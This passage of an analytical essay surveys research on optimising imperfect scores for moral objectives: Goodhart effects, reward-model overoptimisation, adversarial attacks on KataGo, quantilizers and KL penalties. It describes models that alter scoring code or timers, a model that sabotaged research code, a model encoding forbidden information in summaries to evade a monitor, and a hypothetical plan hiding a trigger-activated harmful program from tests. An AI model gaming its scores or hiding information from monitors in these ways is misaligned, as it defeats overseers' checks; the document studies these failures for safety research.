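Light tails are not enough for safety, because the theorem that true value keeps rising also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error depends on the true value. Suppose again that true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for mediocre options in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An option that scores above 10 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large error than an accurately scored one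 worth more than 10. So nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options, and their average true value never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, because the best mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalisation that doesn't assume independence.

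Independence is a doubtful assumption for expected moral value, because the same small error in a probability changes the expected value more when the stakes are higher. Options with the largest stakes therefore tend to have the largest errors, and a system that searches for the highest expected value will tend to find plans with a tiny, overestimated chance of an enormous benefit. Designers could cap the score, but if the benefits really can be enormous, the cap would introduce an error of its own. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its designers capped its rewards.

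### The cost of finding an error

Most of these theorems show that a damaging error exists, or describe what happens in the limit of optimisation. They don't establish how long an optimiser takes to find the error or approach the limit. Finding an error is a search problem, and it may be as intractable as computing the exact objective.

Whether an optimiser can find an error in a score depends less on the number of options than on whether the scores of other options lead towards it. Suppose a plan consists of 60 yes-or-no choices, and the score badly overrates just one of the billion billion combinations. If the other scores give no information about where it is, even a very fast optimiser may need decades to find it. But if each choice that matches the overrated combination raises the score a little, the optimiser can change one choice at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and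 find the combination after about 60 trials.

Trained scores often provide such a lead, because a neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs and an algorithm can calculate which small change would raise it most. Kwa and colleagues used a search method guided by this kind of calculation to look for texts that a reward model overrates, since there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to check them all. They found no sign of heavy tails, but they note that a more powerful search might find them.

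Designers who look for errors are at a disadvantage because they have to compare the score with the true value, which takes a lot of computation. The optimiser uses only the score, and it will find the errors that matter by searching for high scores.

The risk therefore depends on the optimiser's power relative to the quality of the approximation. In the example with a million plans, 10,000 random draws carry a 9.5 per cent risk of choosing a disaster. If the designers improve the score until it overrates only one plan instead of ten, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. If the optimiser then makes 100,000 draws, the risk returns to 9.5 per cent. A more accurate version of Premise 4 would be that optimisation exploits errors when the optimiser improves faster than the score. A designer with an exact objective can respond by using more computing time on each score, but that leaves the system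 with fewer scores to learn from.

### Stumbling on an error and looking for one

A system in training can exploit an error without understanding the score. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so an overrated output only has to appear once or twice to become more common. If one output in 100,000 is overrated, a training run that samples 64,000 outputs has a 47 per cent chance of producing at least one. If exploiting an error takes a long and unusual sequence of actions, training may never produce that sequence unless the early steps also score well.

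A system that understands how the score works can work out which plans the score would overrate and produce one at the first attempt, without having to find it by chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this adversarial Goodhart, in which a system actively manipulates the proxy. According to the paper, the models it tested in 2022 were unlikely to be capable of this, and its measurements may not apply to systems that are.

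Such a system might simply be pursuing a high score, like the people who bred cobras for the reward, or it might be using the score to reach some other goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of the second case in which an agent acts first and a regulator then selects by score. Suppose an AI system drafts plans for a city, and the city's planners choose the one with the highest score. If the system submits only overrated plans that serve its own goal, the planners will choose one that serves that goal. Choosing more strictly by score makes this worse, because the plans with the largest errors get the highest scores.

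A deliberate exploiter can also use the computational difficulty that stops a blind search. For example, a system could write a plan that includes a program that causes harm only when it receives a certain 60-bit string. The system chooses the string first, so writing the program takes almost no computation. A score that tests the program on random inputs will almost certainly miss the harm, and finding the string may require trying a billion billion possibilities. Testing ten times as many inputs would hardly help, because the system could add four bits to the string and make the search sixteen times longer.

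## What happened when learned scores were optimised

### Go, where the objective is exact

In the board game Go, the objective is exact and undisputed, because the rules determine who has won when play stops. Positions in the middle of a game also have exact values, since under rules that exclude draws, one of the players can always force a win. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can work out which player that is until a game is nearly over. Go programs therefore rely on a learned approximation, and researchers have tested what happens when an opponent looks for errors in that approximation.

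*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has a *policy head*, which suggests moves, and a *value head*, which estimates the probability of winning from a given position. Before each move, KataGo searches through likely continuations and applies the value head to the resulting positions. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined.

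KataGo trains by playing against itself. After each game, the learning algorithm compares the value head's estimates with the result and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Suppose the value head gives a 90 per cent chance of winning in a certain kind of position, but KataGo wins from there only half the time. The search will steer towards such positions, so optimising the estimate will produce games that KataGo loses more often than predicted, and training on those games will lower the estimate.

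In ordinary play, KataGo without search is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. When it searches with 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than any human. More search optimises the value head's estimates harder, so optimising a learned approximation harder can improve the true results.

Wang and colleagues then trained other programs to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run its network on any position, but could not inspect the network's parameters. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

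They trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe. With 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move, even on an expensive home computer.

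Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo because the value head's estimates are badly wrong for positions with rings of stones. In a typical loss, the value head puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Self-play evidently produced too few of these positions to correct the estimates. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

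### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. The existing adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, one of which was to continue the KataGo developers' method for longer. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

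The researchers also alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. A version of KataGo with a different network design also lost to ring attacks.

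The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that after the developers' repair, the adversary needed more computation for each gain in its win rate, and they think much more training of this kind might make exploitation require too much computation to be practical. So far, though, adversaries have mostly responded to corrections by finding variants of the known errors.

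### What Go has that morality lacks

Go shows that an approximation can have exploitable errors even when the objective it approximates is exact. But KataGo's developers had a true result at the end of every game, which designers of a moral score would lack. When KataGo loses, the result settles whether the value head was wrong, and the loss becomes training data.

An act's consequences have no clear end point as a game of Go does, so designers would have to cut them off somewhere and approximate the rest. A Go program also has the exact rules, so it can generate millions of realistic games, whereas a simulator of society would contain its own errors.

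The comparison with Go is also limited because KataGo faced an opponent that gained from its mistakes, and a system trained on a moral score has no such opponent. If designers keep updating the score with true results during training, the system is in roughly the position of KataGo's own search, which mostly benefits from the value head. If they freeze the score, the system's position is closer to the adversary's, because it interacts repeatedly with a fixed network and whatever that network scores highly becomes more common.

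### The experiment of 2022

Developers commonly train language models against a frozen reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of this training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed the true value of many responses, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its "gold" score as the true value.

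The researchers used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the training signal.

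To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the distribution of responses has moved away from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. They wrote d for its square root and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

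α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both vary from one proxy to another and between the two methods. Best-of-n sampling can do real damage, but slowly. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at about 1,400 responses. It falls to 1.16 at 60,000 responses, and would return to its starting value only at about 200 billion.

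The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing.

The gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This goes against the expectation that a more capable system exploits a score more, but both models are very small by current standards.

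This experiment is a fairly close match to the argument about formal objectives. The gold model is an exact function, the proxies approximate it, and optimising the proxies eventually lowered the exact function's value. The gold model doesn't measure moral truth, but the pattern doesn't depend on what it measures. The main difference is that the researchers could compute the gold score at any point, so they could see when it began to fall.

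### Later experiments

Some training methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using verdicts from the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The problem persists without an explicit proxy because the comparisons still give only partial information about what people want.

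Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on the average gain in gold score:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

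The theorem relies on a simplified model in which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data set, whereas real reward models generalise. Still, a curve with the same dependence on M accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gold scores. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a moral score safe by collecting more examples, especially if each example takes a lot of computation.

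The theorem also assumes that designers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their true values. A designer with an exact function might do better by calculating the true values of the responses that currently have the highest proxy scores. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer kind of score. Each medical or scientific question has a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model, the judge, checks which ones a response meets. The researchers trained against a cheap judge because they could not afford to train against a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much for the same amount of text. Every 20 training steps, they had the stronger judge grade the same responses to questions from a separate test. Training against the cheap judge is a small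 example of the step from premises 1 and 2 to line 3, except that the obstacle was money rather than intractability.

On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but being too strict by a fixed amount would not explain why its scores fell while the weaker judge's rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the responses became more uniform and followed templates, which suggests that the model had learned to satisfy the criteria superficially.

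Researchers disagree about how generally the true value rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an analysis in which the true value may instead improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which behaviour the proxy's errors favour. Most of the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues showed no decline in the true value. The evidence from language models is more worrying because it involves proxies that people actually use.

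### Rare rewards and late outcomes

An exact objective can also be hard to train on because it rarely gives feedback. A robot that receives 1 for finishing a long task and 0 otherwise may try thousands of times before it gets a 1. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how experts do this. Experts adjust the rewards by trial and error until the system does well on the true measure, but the resulting rewards can work badly with another learning algorithm or different settings.

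Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each action on its own, while the algorithm maximises total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 1 point for each step it spends beside the customer's door and 10 points for delivering the parcel, which ends the task. Each reward looks sensible on its own, but a robot that waits by the door for 20 steps scores more than one that delivers at once.

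A moral objective that sums welfare over centuries would give feedback even less often than the robot's did. Designers would have to invent intermediate rewards and, unlike the experts, they could not check these rewards against the true measure. They would have this problem even if they could evaluate a finished history of the world instantly.

When people rate a chatbot's advice immediately, they rely on their predictions of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence those predictions. For example, a shopping assistant may get a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), which shows raters a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the feature is missing, before asking for a rating. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants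 and courses, training on these ratings produced more helpful and honest advice than training on immediate ratings.

RLHS brings the score closer to what a consequentialist cares about without needing a formula for value. But it works best when the relevant outcome comes soon and is easy to recognise. For example, a customer learns within days whether a television was a good purchase. Raters can't observe long-run effects in this way, and a simulation of those effects would only reflect its designers' assumptions.

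### Reward hacking in frontier models

The most capable current models also exploit scores that are not learned approximations. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in 2025 that several of them had obtained high scores on programming tasks by changing the scoring code or exploiting faults in it. In one case, a model that was supposed to make a program faster altered the timer instead. When asked, the models could say that this was not what the user wanted. Later that year, the AI company Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also behaved badly in other situations, and sometimes tried to sabotage research code.

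These cases support premise 4, that strong optimisation exploits errors, and they suggest that capable models can find errors by analysing how the score works, as well as by chance. They are not evidence for or against premise 1, because the correct score in a programming task is often easy to compute and the designers had written a faulty test. Designers can usually fix such a fault once they notice it. An error in a moral score might be harder to notice, since nobody would have the right answer to compare it with.

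*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most documented reward hacking did little harm, but argues that this would change with much more capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe, even in settings where simple or random behaviour is safe. This result would apply to a fixed approximation of a formal objective that captured value, though not to the objective itself.

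### Learning to predict moral judgments

Researchers have also trained models to score moral situations directly. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The part on utilitarianism comes closest to a formal objective. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. In one pair, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry detergent capsule. Training teaches a model to give the more pleasant scenario in each pair a higher score, and the test counts how often the model orders a pair correctly.

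Hendrycks and colleagues called the models' overall performance on ETHICS low but promising. They removed many superficial clues from the test data so a model could not succeed just by reacting to unpleasant words.

Even a model that ordered every pair correctly would have learned only a small part of utilitarianism. Each scenario describes one person's experience, while a utilitarian has to add up the experiences of everyone an act affects, and correct ordering isn't enough for that. Suppose two models order three experiences correctly, but one scores them 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 1, 2 and 100. By the first model's scores, giving two people the middle experience is as good as giving one person the worst and the other the best, since both options total 4. By the second model's scores, the unequal option is much better, at 101 to 4.

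*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On new situations from the same collection, it gave the right judgment 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the general language model GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has biases and contradicts itself.

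That average gives little protection against an optimiser. If Delphi had an independent 7.2 per cent chance of wrongly approving each bad act, a system that proposed 50 different bad acts would have about a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

Researchers also dispute what Delphi approximates. Jiang and colleagues say that it describes people's moral judgments and does not define what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a system that issues moral judgments inevitably prescribes, whatever its designers intended. The paper also argues that judgments from a diverse population conflict, so a model that reproduced them all would contradict itself. If so, even a Delphi that reproduced people's judgments perfectly would not perfectly match any consistent moral objective.

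### Using moral scores as rewards

Several groups have gone further and optimised a moral score. Jiang and colleagues mention work that used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games towards socially acceptable behaviour. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also uses text-based games. One of its agents trains with a penalty for actions that a learned model predicts to be harmful, and another has access to the correct labels for ethical violations. This allows a learned moral score to be compared with the labels it approximates. However, those labels are human annotations and do not come from calculating consequences.

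A moral reward can go wrong even when it is written by hand rather than learned. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent in a simple simulated world had to avoid pushing people off a bridge. Its reward penalised only direct violations of this rule, and the agent learned to exploit the gap. The designers had expressed the obligation incorrectly, an error that an exact and correct objective would have avoided.

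*MoralReason* (2025) trains a language model to decide and reason according to a named moral theory. Its data are 680 ambiguous scenarios with examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning. The reward depends on whether the model reaches the decision that the chosen theory supports and on how it argues. The paper reports that the trained models could apply a theory to new situations. But the utilitarian reward depends on the kind of decision and argument the model gives, and nobody calculated the welfare each option would produce.

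In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model being trained grades its own moral answers by assessing whether they satisfy given ethical criteria. An answer earns 2.5 points if the model gives "yes" at least about 73 per cent of the probability shared between "yes" and "no". An answer to a mathematics problem earns the same 2.5 points if a program confirms that it is correct. The learning algorithm treats these rewards alike, although the mathematics reward depends on a proof-like check and the moral reward depends on the model's own assessment.

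De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested how such self-grading affects moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that the two duties in each conflicted. A small language model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism. It then compared each set of eight in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged best.

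The model judged arguments reasonably well. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments and the model gave a consistent verdict, it agreed with them 93.3 per cent of the time. Training hardly changed its accuracy. But the reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature, and the model came to use them much more often.

The effects on moral judgment were mixed. In ambiguous cases, the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the model accepted users' slanted descriptions of a situation more often, and it still sided with whoever told the story in about 44 per cent of cases. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The fall is small, but the researchers had hoped better arguments would improve the model's judgment. Some of the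 improvement from training was in how decisive the arguments sounded.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained an approximation to a formal moral objective, optimised a system against it and then measured the result with the exact function. The studies of reward models could check their results against an exact function, but that function represented another language model's preferences. The studies of moral scores used people's labels or the model's own judgements as the check, rather than an exact function. Karwowski and colleagues could compute the true reward exactly, but their rewards were random numbers, and they made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one instead of training a model to learn it.

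Researchers could run the missing experiment on a small scale. In Lindner and colleagues' planning tasks, the exact value of a plan's final state is easy to calculate. They could train a network to predict that value from a sample of plans, search for plans with higher and higher predicted values, and record the regret at each stage. They could then repeat the search, using the exact function to correct the network on the plans it rated highest, as KataGo's training does with the results of games. The difference in regret would indicate how much an exact objective helps when designers can compute it only occasionally. The result might not carry over to worlds too large for exact calculation, but if regret kept rising even in small worlds despite the corrections, that would be strong evidence for premise 4.

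## Limiting how hard an approximation is optimised

Designers who cannot correct every error in a score can still limit how hard a system optimises it. In the example with a million plans, ten of them disasters that the score wrongly ranks first, the true value of the chosen plan peaked at about 220 random draws and then fell. Several methods are designed to stop near such a peak when its location is unknown. They keep the system close to some familiar range of behaviour, where the score is assumed to be reliable.

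### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Designers choose a distribution D of actions that they trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

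The safety guarantee depends on a fact that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. A quantilizer performs no action more than 1/q times as often as D does. Let h(a) be the harm that the score overlooks in action a, and let D(a) and Q(a) be the action's probabilities under D and under the quantilizer. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under D

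This holds even if an enemy decided which actions the score overrates.

If D gives each of the million plans the same probability and q is 0.001, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1,000 plans. Ten of those are disasters, so the risk of disaster is 1 per cent, the most the bound allows. The expected true value is about 98, whereas a system that always takes the top-scoring plan gets −100. With q at 0.0001, the risk is 10 per cent and the expected value drops to 80. The best q here is about 0.006, but designers could work that out only if they knew how many disasters there were and how bad they were.

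The quantilizer needs only an average-case guarantee, which designers can get by testing. If serious errors affect fewer than one in 1,000 actions in D, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose a seriously misjudged action less than once in 100 choices, whereas an ordinary optimiser might choose one every time. Quantilizing answers premise 4, that strong optimisation exploits errors, but only by giving up strong optimisation.

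The guarantee depends on the random choice. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system penalised for unusual actions can still lose the guarantee if it always takes the single action with the best mix of score and familiarity. It then takes that action with certainty, although D might have given it a probability of one in a million.

The research organisation Forethought, in a reply to a newsletter reader, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n sampling comes close to a quantilizer, because a system can choose an action only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times D(a). So 100 draws give at least as much protection as the 1/q bound with q = 0.01.

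### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The bound weakens quickly when a system makes many choices and a harm requires a particular sequence of them. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of 20 steps separately, it could be 10²⁰ times as likely as D to complete the harmful sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But the algorithm is for problems with a finite set of states, and a realistic world has far too many to list.

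The 1/q bound gives less protection when hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in D's average. Suppose that half the actions in D have hidden benefits worth 1,000 units and the other half have hidden harms of the same size, so D's hidden effects average to zero. If the score ranks the harmful half above the other, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 performs only harmful actions. The bound still holds for the harms counted alone, but D's expected harm is then 500, so the bound allows 1,000. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right model for a fully general system, because its actions could have complex effects on the whole future. The long-run consequences that worry Greaves are therefore a problem for the quantilizer too, unless they cancel in expectation for each action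 separately.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted distribution. In one, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. Systems that maximised the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings in a task involving a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. These included pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

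### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop training before the true value falls. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this by treating the score and the true value as directions in a space of policies. The designers assume that the angle between these directions is at most θ. They stop training when the score's rate of increase, per unit of change in the policy, falls below sin θ times the fastest rate possible.

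In the earlier example, a robot divides ten hours between two tasks, and its score swaps the value of an hour on each. The angle between the score and the true value is about 37 degrees, and its sine is 0.6. The score rises at the maximum rate until all ten hours are assigned. The rate then falls to 0.32 of the maximum, which is below 0.6, so the rule stops training. The true value at that point is 13.3, and further training would lower it to 10.

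Stopping there leaves the robot well short of the best possible 20. Karwowski and colleagues limit the regret as follows, when both rewards are scaled to length 1:

regret ≤ (greatest distance between any two policies) − (distance travelled) × cos θ

Each unit of distance travelled in the score's direction gains cos θ units of true value. For the robot, the formula bounds regret at about 18.3 in the original units, while the actual regret is 6.7. So the rule reliably prevents a decline, but the bound does not guarantee a good result.

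In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that true reward had declined in only about a fifth of the runs without the rule. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the designers assume too small an angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

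An exact objective would help here. Karwowski and colleagues note that designers can estimate the angle directly if they can evaluate the true reward, even if doing so is resource-intensive. Otherwise, they have to guess from the training method and the amount of data.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models usually let training continue but subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a *base policy*, typically the model before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

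Their assumption is that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

where the true gain is also in standard deviations and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer that uses the base policy as its trusted distribution has a χ² of 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Keeping the top half of outputs raises the average score by 0.80 and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Keeping the top 1 per cent raises the average score by 2.67, but the bound then allows a true loss of 4.1. Even a correlation of 0.8 therefore justifies only gentle optimisation, unless designers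 know more about the errors.

A penalty that compares only a policy's actions with those of the base policy can miss large differences in their effects. In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, a controller gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions.

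| True reward | Traffic control | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The first two columns are in thousands, and higher is better throughout. For the language model, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent. Any penalty is far better than none. The chi-squared penalty is much better than the usual one for glucose control, but for the language model the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which designers can find only by measuring the true reward.

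KL penalties can fail when errors have heavy tails, like those Kwa and colleagues studied. Suppose the base policy produces an output overrated by a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, roughly what an error density of 1/x⁴ implies. A policy that produces this output once in 1,000 times raises the average score by 1,000, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.03. The true value may not improve. The chi-squared divergence would be about 10¹², so a penalty based on it would rule this policy out.

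### Pessimistic scores

Designers can also make the score more conservative. One method is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models and give each output the lowest of their scores. If five models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of overrating a bad plan, the lowest score is too high only when all five overrate it, a chance of one in ten billion. But models that learn from the same data or share a simplification tend to make the same mistakes. For example, five approximations that all ignore welfare after the fourth step will all miss a harm at the fifth.

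Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid relying on a handful of models. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the system to do well on whichever of them is worst for it. They work out this worst case exactly. In standard deviations of true reward, and with g and χ² as before, the true gain is at least

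rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The new bound is more accurate. In the example above, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.28 when the system keeps the top half of outputs, and reduces the possible loss from 4.1 to 3.6 when it keeps the top 1 per cent. But both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new one does not let designers optimise any harder before they lose the guarantee of an improvement.

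Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's in five environments. Some advantage was expected, because their method maximises worst-case reward, but they also found higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. If the designers know that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, the method can show which features the worst case depends on. It still can't protect a system in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because correlations measured under that policy don't restrict the rewards there.

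### Approving steps in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) criticise penalties and quantilizers because designers cannot easily tell how strong the restraint should be. A policy's distance from the base policy is not directly connected to how dangerous it is. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, limits how far ahead the learning algorithm optimises.

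Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows, so a system can learn to take actions whose only use is to make a later deception possible. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score. To give this score, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code passed them easily but was often wrong. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model wrote them. The MONA model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on the training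 reward, but higher on separate, more thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to encode the nationality in its summaries without mentioning it, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, and the results were much the same. This is good evidence that the short horizon works, but weaker evidence that approval guides the model.

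The overseer's approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary, the model being trained learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. They raise a related objection to RLHS, which shows raters simulated outcomes. Such feedback may stop a chatbot from misleading a customer in one answer, but it can also reward a longer strategy that produces outcomes that look good.

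### A forecast instead of the consequences

Kanwal and colleagues' formula adds up welfare now and at every later step. MONA keeps the first term and replaces the rest with the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast were exactly the value of continuing in the best way, choosing one step at a time would give the best policy overall. But that forecast is the infinite sum that, by premise 1, nobody can compute. Their more useful result is that if the forecast is the value of continuing as a particular expert would, the system does at least as well as that expert by the measured reward.

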